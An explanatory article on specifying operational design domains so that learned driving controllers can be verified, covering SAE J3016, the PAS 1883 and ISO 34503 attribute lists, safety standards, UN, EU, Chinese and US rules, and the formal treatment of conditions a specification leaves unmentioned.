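# Specifying operational design domains so that learned driving and drone controllers can be verified

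## What is an operational design domain, and why does a learned controller need one?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated vehicle or aircraft intend it to work. One vehicle's ODD may cover a single military base in daylight, while another's may cover most of a city, at night and in rain. No vehicle drives safely everywhere, so anyone who claims that a vehicle is safe has to say where and when. The idea comes from road vehicles, and engineers in aviation, rail and shipping have since adopted versions of it, according to *VeriODD* (2025). Engineers use the ODD to derive design requirements, generate test scenarios and analyse risks, according to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026).

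The usual starting point is J3016, a document by SAE International (2021), a standards body for automotive and aerospace engineering. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on prescribed roads. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, contrasts a slow urban shuttle, which shares its fixed routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with a "motorway chauffeur" that needs a dry, divided, four-lane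 motorway.

A feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and it works as designed only when all of those variables are within their limits at the same time. However, SAE does not necessarily count a short lapse in one condition as leaving the ODD. In its example, a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The feature continues for a while using a digital map or the vehicle in front, and prompts the human to take over only if the lines disappear for longer. SAE leaves the automated system to determine when a change in conditions requires a fallback.

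### The ODD and the levels of automation

J3016 is better known for its six levels of driving automation. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. They also depend on who performs the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD.

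| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A human who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

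At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the system must bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. That may mean pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. A Level 5 system has the same duties but isn't limited to an ODD.

Levels 4 and 5 therefore differ in scope, and a passenger would not see the difference. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* gives the example of Waymo's robotaxis, which complete trips with nobody in the driver's seat but remain at Level 4 because they do so within defined places and conditions. Adding new cities or winter weather would enlarge the ODD without changing the level. As an example of a limit, the article cites the flooding of May 2026, when Waymo vehicles met flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio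 and the company suspended or restricted some of its operations. This is a fair example, but it doesn't show the gap between the levels well, because SAE lists flooded roads, white-out snow and glare ice among the conditions that might stop a Level 5 vehicle too. Level 5's "unlimited" ODD means wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle in that region.

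The level alone is a poor guide to how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades because their ODD is very simple, while a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather has a much harder driving task. SAE therefore requires both the level and the ODD for an accurate description of a feature. It also warns that manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. A Level 5 vehicle that fails on a particular road does not drop to Level 4. Manufacturers also determine the ODD, sometimes on commercial grounds. A declared ODD is therefore a statement of intent, and showing that the vehicle drives safely within it requires separate evidence.

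J3016 imposes no requirements, but other documents do, including ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, which governs how to specify an ODD. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy but find a mismatch between the clarity it provides and what its users understand. They add that a clearly better replacement is hard to devise.

### Operational domain, ODD and ODD specification

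Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and never relates the ODD to the wider world it belongs to. These omissions directly affect verification. Shakeri distinguishes three terms that engineers often use interchangeably.

The *operational domain* (OD) is the wider world, described by attributes of its terrain and infrastructure, its weather and other environmental phenomena, and its traffic. An attribute is a measurable property, such as the type of road or the presence of a pedestrian. The OD is not specific to any vehicle.

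The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the part of the operational domain in which a specific system is designed to operate safely. If engineers replace a camera, the ODD may grow or shrink even though the roads and weather stay the same.

The *ODD specification* is the finite set of statements that define which part of the OD is the ODD. The ODD may contain infinitely many conditions, such as every speed between 0 and 60 km/h, but one line of text can specify all of those speeds.

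The specification of an operational design domain can misdescribe the domain. It may include conditions that the designers never had in mind, or omit some that they meant to cover. People who treat the specification and the domain as the same thing will have trouble saying what went wrong.

Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy". A taxonomy in this field is a tree of categories, with general headings such as weather at the top and particular kinds of rain or fog further down. It classifies the attributes of the whole operational domain, regardless of the vehicle, so Shakeri would call it an OD taxonomy. Two years later, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* still uses "ODD taxonomy".

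An ontology is an explicit, formal account of the kinds of entity in a domain and the relations among them, for instance that a hard shoulder is part of a motorway. A tree of categories has little room for such relations, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures and needs more general concepts.

Shakeri illustrates the terms with a small example. The system is "only allowed to operate on motorways", only "where pedestrians are prohibited", and with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Shakeri then gives each of these three conditions a mathematical form that a computer could evaluate. The speed limit doesn't quite fit Shakeri's definition of the operational domain, because it applies to the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose controller is under discussion), whereas the definition is based on the vehicle's surroundings.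 SAE's examples also mix conditions on the vehicle with conditions on its surroundings.

### Why learning sharpens the need

Every automated vehicle has limits, whether or not its controller is learned. Hawkins describes two sources of these limits in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York. The vehicle may fail to interpret its surroundings correctly, as when bright sunlight hits a camera at an oblique angle, or it may interpret them correctly but be unable to act reliably, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance.

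A controller is the part of the system that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rules for this behaviour, such as braking when the gap to the car in front falls below some value. A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation. If the network learns a rule about the gap, that rule is spread across the numbers in a form that engineers cannot simply read.

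Engineers lose a check when they replace hand-written rules with a learned controller. A reviewer can search the rules for snow and discover that the programmers never considered it. A network trained only on dry roads will still output a steering angle on a snowy road, and the angle doesn't indicate that the training never covered snow.

However many hours of driving data a developer collects, they also come from only certain roads and weather, and whether that is enough depends on what the vehicle is for. An ODD gives the developer something to measure the data against. Hawkins recommends using it to assess the coverage of training and validation datasets, which would reveal a gap if, for example, the ODD included rain but the data did not. If the ODD itself omits an important condition, the whole assurance process may miss it, and an unanticipated hazard may follow.

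Experts have traditionally drawn up the ODD by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead proposes constructing it from data, using recorded samples as anchor points for mathematical functions that together mark out a bounded region. This ties the claim to the evidence, but it does not show that the recorded conditions are the ones the vehicle will meet.

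Nobody can check the claim that a controller is "safe", because any vehicle will fail under some combination of road, weather and other drivers, and nobody can list every driving situation in advance. A test could refute a narrower claim, such as "on a motorway with no pedestrians, at no more than 60 km/h, the ego vehicle will stop before it hits a stationary car in its lane", though this claim still needs to specify how wet the road is. A mathematical proof about a neural network also needs such limits, since it has to start from a stated set of inputs.

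Once the conditions are fixed, Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they cease to hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by achieving a minimal risk condition. Developers who cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further. A smaller domain makes safe driving inside it easier to demonstrate, but the vehicle becomes less useful and will reach the edge of the domain more often, so safety depends more on detecting when the conditions cease to hold.

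### Verification, validation and a person on the hard shoulder

Engineers distinguish two ways of being wrong about such a system. Verification is the check that the system meets its specification. Validation is the check that the specification is right for the world. (In machine learning a "validation set" is something else, a portion of data that developers hold back from training in order to check a model.)

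Both checks involve the ODD. *VeriODD* treats it as part of the functional specification of a safety-critical system, and therefore as something to verify. For the motorway system, an engineer could verify that the controller refuses to engage on a rural road, stays below 60 km/h and brakes for a stationary queue. The controller could pass all these tests and still kill someone if the specification omits something found on motorways.

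Developers look for such omissions during validation, but no procedure is sure to find them all. Hawkins finds the large overlap between published lists of ODD attributes somewhat reassuring, but notes that no list guarantees completeness. Developers have to judge each ODD description case by case. Adding detail does not always help, because a very detailed description can become too large to handle. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description of the whole environment, refining an element where extra detail turns out to affect the vehicle, and revising the description based on experience on the road.

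Suppose the motorway system is driving at 50 km/h in heavy traffic, and 80 metres ahead a person is walking along the hard shoulder away from a broken-down car. Is this situation inside the ODD?

The statement "where pedestrians are prohibited" could refer to the law. The prohibition still applies when someone is walking on the shoulder, so that situation is inside the domain. The safety claim then covers people on the shoulder, and the developers should have trained and tested the controller with them. The statement could also mean that no pedestrian is present, which is how Shakeri reads it. The system would then have to detect the pedestrian to recognise that it has left its domain, and either hand over to a human or stop on a motorway with someone walking beside it.

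Even under the factual reading, the case remains ambiguous. Shakeri's attribute is true when a pedestrian is "on the road", which may or may not include a walker on the hard shoulder. The vehicle will also pass the person in about six seconds, so the episode might count as a brief disturbance of the kind that SAE allows for with faded lane lines. Verification cannot settle these questions, because it takes the specification as given and the English sentence permits either answer.

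## What do road-safety standards and rules require of an operational design domain?

A phrase like "where pedestrians are prohibited" must be defined before anyone can test a car against it. Technical standards give engineers a common vocabulary for the ODD and methods for building a safety argument on it, but companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulations set the conditions for selling a vehicle or using it on the road. Under nearly all of these documents, the manufacturer writes the ODD, and the main difference between them is who checks it.

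### A shared list of conditions

The international list of ODD attributes began in Britain. Khastgir (2020) drew up *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which engineers usually call PAS 1883, for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The steering group included the Met Office, the insurer AXA XL and Wayve, which develops driving software. PAS 1883 contributed to ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published in August 2023, mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

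Both documents sort conditions under three headings. *Scenery* covers anything fixed in place, including things that change state, such as traffic lights. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* cover traffic and the ego vehicle. Each heading is divided into attributes, many of which have units.

| Heading | Attribute | How PAS 1883 expresses it |
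|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway, radial (A) road, distributor (B) road, minor road, slip road, parking, shared space |
| Scenery | Surface condition | Icy, flooded, snow-covered, standing water, wet, contaminated, mirage |
| Environment | Wind | Average speed in m/s over a stated interval, plus the strongest 3-second gust |
| Environment | Rain | mm/h, with the time and area over which someone measured it |
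| Environment | Snow | Visibility: light above 1 km, moderate 0.5–1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Environment | Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, low ambient light between them |
| Dynamic | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate, type of road user, presence of special vehicles |
| Dynamic | Ego vehicle | Speed, and optionally a fixed route |

PAS 1883 does not specify units for traffic. A data schema from ASCS, a German association for vehicle simulation, supplies some of them, with density in vehicles per kilometre and flow in vehicles per hour.

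A limit can be ambiguous even when it has a number and a unit. PAS 1883 suggests 7.6 mm/h as the line between moderate and heavy rain, but rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. A rain gauge may record an average of 6 mm/h while the car passes through a burst several times heavier. Khastgir therefore requires the developer to state the measuring interval and area along with the limit. For fog, "visibility" measures what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light. The same fog can obscure a camera and a laser scanner to different degrees.

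The list helps with the person on the hard shoulder from the previous section. PAS 1883 puts the legal prohibition under road type and the people actually present under dynamic elements. ISO's term for these people, "traffic agent", covers anyone who uses a road, "including sidewalk and other adjacent spaces", which presumably includes a hard shoulder. A developer who works through the list would therefore write separate entries for the prohibition and the walker, but would still have to decide whether the car can cope with the walker.

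Other researchers have divided the same conditions differently. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) describes the detail of ISO 34503 as a drawback for comparing systems. It reduces the standard's categories to country, road users, road types and environmental conditions, and omits wind and temperature. By contrast, Mendiboure and colleagues merged several published taxonomies into one with six headings, including digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

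### From the list to a specification

PAS 1883 includes an example ODD specification, written first as a checklist and then as sentences. The vehicle may use motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not minor roads. The road must have at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide, and a surface of asphalt or concrete. The sentences also exclude motorways when it rains, an exception that the checklist cannot express.

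The example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a specification can differ from what its author meant. Slip roads are on the PAS 1883 list of road types, yet neither version of the example mentions them, so a reader cannot tell whether the vehicle may leave the motorway. The checklist rules out "other special purpose" lanes, but the sentences omit them. The sentences also misstate the limit on bends by allowing a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is 2 millimetres. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, or bends with a radius of 500 m or more. A program that generated test roads from the text would not correct this mistake, as a human reader does without noticing.

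PAS 1883 lets developers choose how much detail to give, but if they allow a general category, they accept every condition within it, named or not. For example, a developer who allows all surface conditions accepts ice and floods. Developers therefore have a reason to be specific, since each detail they leave out broadens the claim they have to support with evidence.

ISO 34503 requires the developer of the driving system to write the ODD and, before deployment, compare it with other parties' requirements for the place where the vehicle will run. Those parties, such as a city council inviting bids for a shuttle service, can also write their own ODD.

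ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the set of conditions in which people will expect the vehicle to work, and the *current operational domain*, the set of conditions around it right now. If an operator wants to run trucks on one motorway all year, the target operational domain includes every storm on that motorway, but the trucks' ODD may allow nothing heavier than moderate rain. ISO's guidance on which of these two should be larger is confusing. In one paragraph it expects the target domain to exceed the ODD often, and in another it expects the ODD to cover the target domain. Perhaps the first describes what usually happens and the second describes the aim. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

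ISO states that in practice no ODD definition "will be exhaustive enough" to cover everything in the target domain. It relies instead on a boundary that people can check objectively and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it. Developers should also test the vehicle in scenarios outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can use it there by mistake. However, ISO 34503 leaves out both the test procedures for individual attributes and the requirements for monitoring them, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still produce a car that drives badly within its ODD.

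### Hazards, safety cases and training data

Three further standards connect the description to evidence of safety.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The older ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Under ISO 21448, this is a *functional insufficiency*, a shortfall in the system's specification or performance, and the low sun is the *triggering condition* that exposes it. Learned perception often fails this way, because a network can run without any fault and still misclassify what is in front of it.

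The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. For example, they can remove low sun from the ODD, but the car must then detect when the sun is low. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) through analysis, simulation and long test drives, and can then work on the ones they find. Finally, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the scenarios still in Area 3, so this argument rests on how hard the developers searched and how rarely they still find new ones.

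UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, concerns the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers write the ODD as part of this argument and must explain why it describes the intended environment well enough, and how the vehicle detects and responds to leaving it. The standard contains long lists of prompts, many of them about things that design teams tend to forget, and requires an independent assessor to examine the safety case. Because it prescribes no particular test or pass mark, quality depends a good deal on the assessor, who can reject a weak argument.

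ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles. Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the newest of the three standards and the only one written specifically for machine learning in cars. It extends the ODD description to the learned component. An ODD written in terms of roads and rain does not specify which images to collect for training. The development team has to turn it into requirements on the network's inputs and on the datasets used to train and test it, and then show that the data meet those requirements. The standard therefore requires the check on data coverage that Hawkins recommends. IEEE 2846 addresses what a car may assume about how other drivers behave, which none of these three standards settles.

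### China's "operational design condition"

A PAS 1883-style ODD mostly describes the world outside the car. A Level 3 car on a dry, empty motorway is well inside such an ODD even if the person who is supposed to take over has fallen asleep. ISO 34503 addresses this in an optional annex on "operational design conditions", which extend the ODD to the inside of the vehicle. China has a separate national standard for operational design conditions, GB/T 45312-2025.

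China's market regulator and standards administration issued GB/T 45312-2025 for passenger and goods vehicles on 28 February 2025, according to the bibliographic details in 天天值得买 (2026), *GB/T 45312-2025 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统设计运行条件*. The drafters included Huawei, BYD and NIO. The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended, not compulsory.

*自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), an article by a motoring account on the Chinese portal Sina, groups a car's operational design conditions into those of the environment, the occupants and the vehicle. The environmental conditions include potholes, ruts, speed bumps and manhole covers, as well as grades of weather, such as visibility of 200 to 500 metres. For systems that share the driving with a person, the occupants' conditions include the driver's attention, posture and seat belt. The vehicle's conditions include its speed and acceleration and the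 health of its sensors and high-definition map. A camera failure would therefore take the car outside its operational design conditions even if the road and the weather had not changed.

According to the same account, the manufacturer must declare every condition on the standard's list "allowed" or "not allowed". If a condition is allowed, the system must keep recognising it and drive normally. If it is not allowed, the system must either not start or make a safe exit. This rule would have required a declaration about the slip roads in the British example if they were on the list.

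The post also describes the declaration as the carmaker's promise to accept responsibility within the declared limits, but that is the writer's interpretation, and a recommended standard cannot assign legal liability. The account of the declaration rule also deserves some caution because it comes from a motoring blog. ISO's annex supports the general idea of adding the vehicle's interior, but not the Chinese details.

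### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules, voted on two texts for automated driving. The texts have matching technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

The first is a Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, established it by consensus on 24 June, according to the session records in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.) This type of regulation is a model for national law and suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

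The second is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, although news reports that month described the new rules as adopted. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027.

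The Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor the vehicles after they go on sale, according to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that manufacturers must also describe the ODD. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

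An assessor can still run "confirmatory" tests, spot checks of the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of the regulation, has the assessor choose scenarios based on the feature, its ODD and the safety case. The tests may be virtual, and they can cover conditions at the ODD's boundary as well as inside it.

The UN texts do not include a taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD). The Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems' *ADS IWG*, which sets out the drafting group's future work, lists "ODD description taxonomy" among the subjects that the first versions did not address. Two manufacturers can therefore describe the same stretch of road under different headings, and the authority has to work out whether they mean the same thing. Manufacturers could avoid this by using ISO 34503, and many probably will.

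A separate guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. Drafting it has already exposed some difficulties. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, pointed out in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that conditions depend on one another's values, not just their categories. For instance, whether a speed is acceptable may depend on how hard it is raining. Another WMG proposal (2026) corrected a sentence that treated traffic behaviour as part of the ODD, which does not define that behaviour.

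### The European Union and the United States

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios chosen for each use case. The manufacturer describes the system in an information document, which a national type-approval authority examines. In a draft of that document from the European Commission (2021), the ODD entry began with the member states, and the specific areas within them, where the system had been assessed against local traffic rules. If the vehicle reaches the limits of its ODD, it has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) devoted an addendum to testing and the ODD, which suggests that the regulation did not sufficiently explain how to test against an ODD.

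In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards and don't need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. No federal standard yet governs how an automated vehicle drives, and none requires an ODD in a particular form.

That may change. In July 2026 Stillman reported, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. The agency will first ask the public and the industry for comments, and it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The UN texts have a different aim, although the United States voted for one of them. In October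 NHTSA (2026) submitted a paper to the UN drafting group that outlines possible chapters on behavioral competencies and work zones as well as the safety case, so the agency may combine the two approaches.

A competency is something a vehicle can do, such as stopping for a school bus. The difference between a competency and an operational design domain (ODD) matters when a manufacturer excludes a difficult situation, such as road works, from the ODD, because it then makes no claim that its vehicles handle that situation well. But road works can appear overnight on streets that were inside the ODD the day before, and Waymo recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. If a federal test of behaviour in work zones applied to every vehicle regardless of its ODD, manufacturers could not avoid it by excluding road works.

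| Document | Who writes the ODD | Who checks it | At the edge of the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 (voluntary) | Developer, in consultation with others | No outside body by default | Fallback manoeuvre; PAS 1883 also allows a handover or a reduced mode |
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Developer | Developer's own safety process | Developer analyses the exit as a possible hazard |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Developer, within the safety case | Independent assessor | Developer argues that the vehicle detects and handles the exit |
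| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Developer, who derives data requirements from it | Developer's own safety process | Left to the design of the whole vehicle |
| GB/T 45312-2025 (recommended) | Manufacturer, condition by condition | Not set by the declaration itself | System refuses to start or exits safely |
| UN GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Approval authority, or the national regulator under self-certification | Fallback to a safe state |
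| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Type-approval authority | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
| NHTSA plan | Manufacturer, with no prescribed form | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA can order recalls | Not yet decided |

### Who answers for what the list leaves out?

A critic could say that these standards and rules leave the hardest work to the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from doing it lightly. The manufacturer chooses the attributes, the level of detail and which combinations of conditions deserve attention. The road types, wind forces, rain bands, surface conditions and light levels in PAS 1883, with "no rain" and "dry" added where the list omits them, give 7 × 13 × 6 × 8 × 3, or 13,104 combinations, without counting other road users. Some are impossible, such as a dry surface in a cloudburst, but far more remain than anyone will test one by one.

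Combinations matter because a list of separate limits allows every combination of values within those limits. If the ODD allows speeds up to 70 mph and also allows rain, it allows 70 mph in the rain. Khastgir gives the case of a vehicle that may do 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in the wet. The correct condition is "(no rain and speed ≤ 70) or (rain and speed ≤ 40)", which no pair of independent limits can express.

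PAS 1883 recommends sentences over a checklist where conditions depend on one another, and the ISO 34503 format allows conditional statements. The UN safety case must also address such dependencies. A manufacturer that knows about a dangerous combination of conditions can therefore write it down, and an assessor can ask why if it hasn't. The formats don't help manufacturers find these combinations, which takes the kind of search that ISO 21448 describes. Khastgir advises developers to consider heavy rain together with strong wind, but doesn't give a method for finding dangerous combinations.

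On completeness, ASAM accepts, as Hawkins does, that any list of attributes may have gaps, but argues that an ODD can still be complete relative to a chosen list if every attribute on it falls either inside or outside the ODD. A default rule can cover attributes that the definition leaves unspecified. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that a "restrictive" definition excludes them, while a "permissive" one includes them. The vehicle in the British example could use slip roads only under the permissive rule.

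Even the terms on the list can be imprecise. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the delegates postponed the question to a later meeting. PAS 1883 had already counted animals as traffic but set no minimum size.

A restrictive default is safer because it stops a manufacturer from claiming untested conditions simply by not mentioning them. But it doesn't ensure that the car can detect when it has left its ODD. Suppose a storm brings a power cable down across the road, and no attribute in the ODD covers fallen cables. Under the restrictive rule, the car is now outside its ODD and ought to stop. But it may drive on, because its designers never thought of cables and gave it no means of recognising one. The monitoring that the UN rules require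 could reveal the incident and lead the manufacturer to add cables to its list, which would help cars that encounter one later.

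## How can a computer decide whether a situation is inside the domain?

A computer can decide this if engineers give it a list of values describing the situation and a formula that is true or false for any such list. Shakeri builds both from attributes. The motorway example is small enough to work through in full.

### From attributes to a formula

Each attribute has a data type, which is the set of values it can take. The motorway example has three attributes:

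- *road type*, which is motorway, regional or rural
- *pedestrian present*, which is true or false
- *speed*, which is a real number, here in km/h

Attribute values vary with place and time, so Shakeri defines a function that takes an attribute, a time and a pair of coordinates and returns the value.

A tuple is an ordered list with one value for each attribute, such as (motorway, false, 55). The operational domain (OD) is the set of all possible tuples, which mathematicians call the Cartesian product of the data types:

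OD = {motorway, regional, rural} × {true, false} × ℝ

The first two attributes give 3 × 2 = 6 tuples. Adding speed makes the set infinite. It also adds tuples that will never occur, such as a car travelling at 4,000 km/h on a rural road, because the product includes every combination of values.

A statement compares one attribute with one fixed value, using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The comparison has to make sense for the data type, so "road type > motorway" is not a valid statement. A specification joins statements with "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Shakeri's specification for the motorway system is:

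(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60)

The ODD is the set of tuples in the OD for which this formula is true. A program checks whether the car is inside its ODD by putting the current values into the formula.

The situation (motorway, false, 55) is inside the domain because all three statements are true. The situation (motorway, true, 50) is outside. Its road type and speed are acceptable, but a pedestrian is present, and one false statement makes the whole formula false. The calculation is trivial, but it is hard to get correct values from the sensors and to write a formula that matches what the designers meant.

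Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but "and" and "not" can already express simple ones. For example, the rule that Khastgir's vehicle must not exceed 40 mph in the rain can be written as ¬(rain = true ∧ ¬(speed ≤ 40)). The main limitation is that every statement compares an attribute with a constant, so the grammar can't express "no faster than the posted limit", which compares two attributes, or "the lane lines have been missing for more than five seconds", which involves a duration.

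*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* uses a more general definition, in which each situation is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute and a condition can be any set of points. One of its examples, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, limits the sum of two values. Such conditions can express dependencies between attributes, such as how a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. But someone still has to know the dependency, and according to the paper, many are almost impossible to define in advance, particularly those involving weather.

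### What the translation changed

The English sentence that Shakeri's formula came from allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, which most people would take to include 60, but the formula requires a speed below 60. The difference matters because a car set to cruise at 60 would spend most of its time on that boundary.

The change to the pedestrian condition is more serious. "Where pedestrians are prohibited" describes a rule, so a direct translation would be (pedestrian access = prohibited). The formula instead has (pedestrian present = false), which describes whether a pedestrian is there. The situation with the person on the hard shoulder is inside the ODD under the direct translation but outside it under the formula.

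Shakeri seems to have meant that pedestrians must actually be absent, not just prohibited. Motorways generally prohibit pedestrians, so requiring a prohibition would add nothing to "road type = motorway". Shakeri also paraphrases the condition as "in the absence of pedestrians". But an engineer who had only the original sentence could reasonably look up the prohibition in a digital map and never check for people.

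Even the factual version needs more work, because Shakeri evaluates attributes at a point, and for the current situation that point is the car's own position. Taken literally, "pedestrian present" would be false for someone walking 80 metres ahead and would become true only when the car hit them. The definitions also allow a program to evaluate attributes at other places, including the road ahead, but the engineer must then decide how far ahead to check. For example, "a pedestrian is on the carriageway or hard shoulder within 150 metres ahead" would be a usable attribute. Shakeri acknowledges the related problem of whether to treat an object on the road as a point or give it an effective radius.

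The speed condition could also be read as either a rule for the controller or a fact about the vehicle. Shakeri introduces the attribute as the speed the vehicle is allowed to reach, but evaluates it as the vehicle's actual speed. If 60 km/h is a rule for the controller, a car that reaches 70 has malfunctioned inside its ODD. If it is a condition of the ODD, the same car has left its ODD, and a safety claim restricted to the ODD no longer covers it. The manufacturer could then deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that its own controller drove too fast. A limit on the ego vehicle's behaviour should therefore also appear as a requirement on the controller.

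### What happens to conditions that nobody mentioned?

The motorway specification does not mention the road surface. Suppose engineers add a fourth attribute, *surface*, which can be dry, wet or icy. Is (motorway, false, 55, icy) inside the ODD?

Shakeri's formula is true for this tuple because it has no condition on the fourth value. Under the permissive rule, which Shakeri adopts, the ODD includes ice, even if its author forgot about ice and the car cannot stop in time on it. Under a restrictive rule, ice is outside the ODD because no statement allows it.

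Applied strictly, however, the restrictive rule also excludes dry roads, because no statement allows them either. ASAM explains in its concept paper for OpenODD, a computer language for ODDs, that a blank ODD allows everything on the chosen list of attributes in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. Under the restrictive rule, the motorway ODD would contain no situations until its author had added statements about the surface, wind, light and other attributes. One of the two draft notations in the paper avoids this by restricting each unmentioned attribute to a default value.

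| Rule for an unmentioned surface | Dry | Wet | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Restrictive, with no default | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Restrictive, with "dry" as the default | Inside | Outside | Outside |

Defaults save a lot of writing, but they become part of the safety claim without appearing in what the specification's author wrote. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned the ISO 34503 taxonomy into templates in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software, and chose the restrictive approach. In their example, the author enters a region (Sweden), a direction of travel, a speed limit and whether the lane is in use. The finished specification also requires clear lane markings and excludes blurred ones, although the author entered nothing about markings.

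Some attributes in the template have no default. For instance, the author must choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic before the program will produce an ODD. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical values explicitly, and leaving out the default forces the author to do so.

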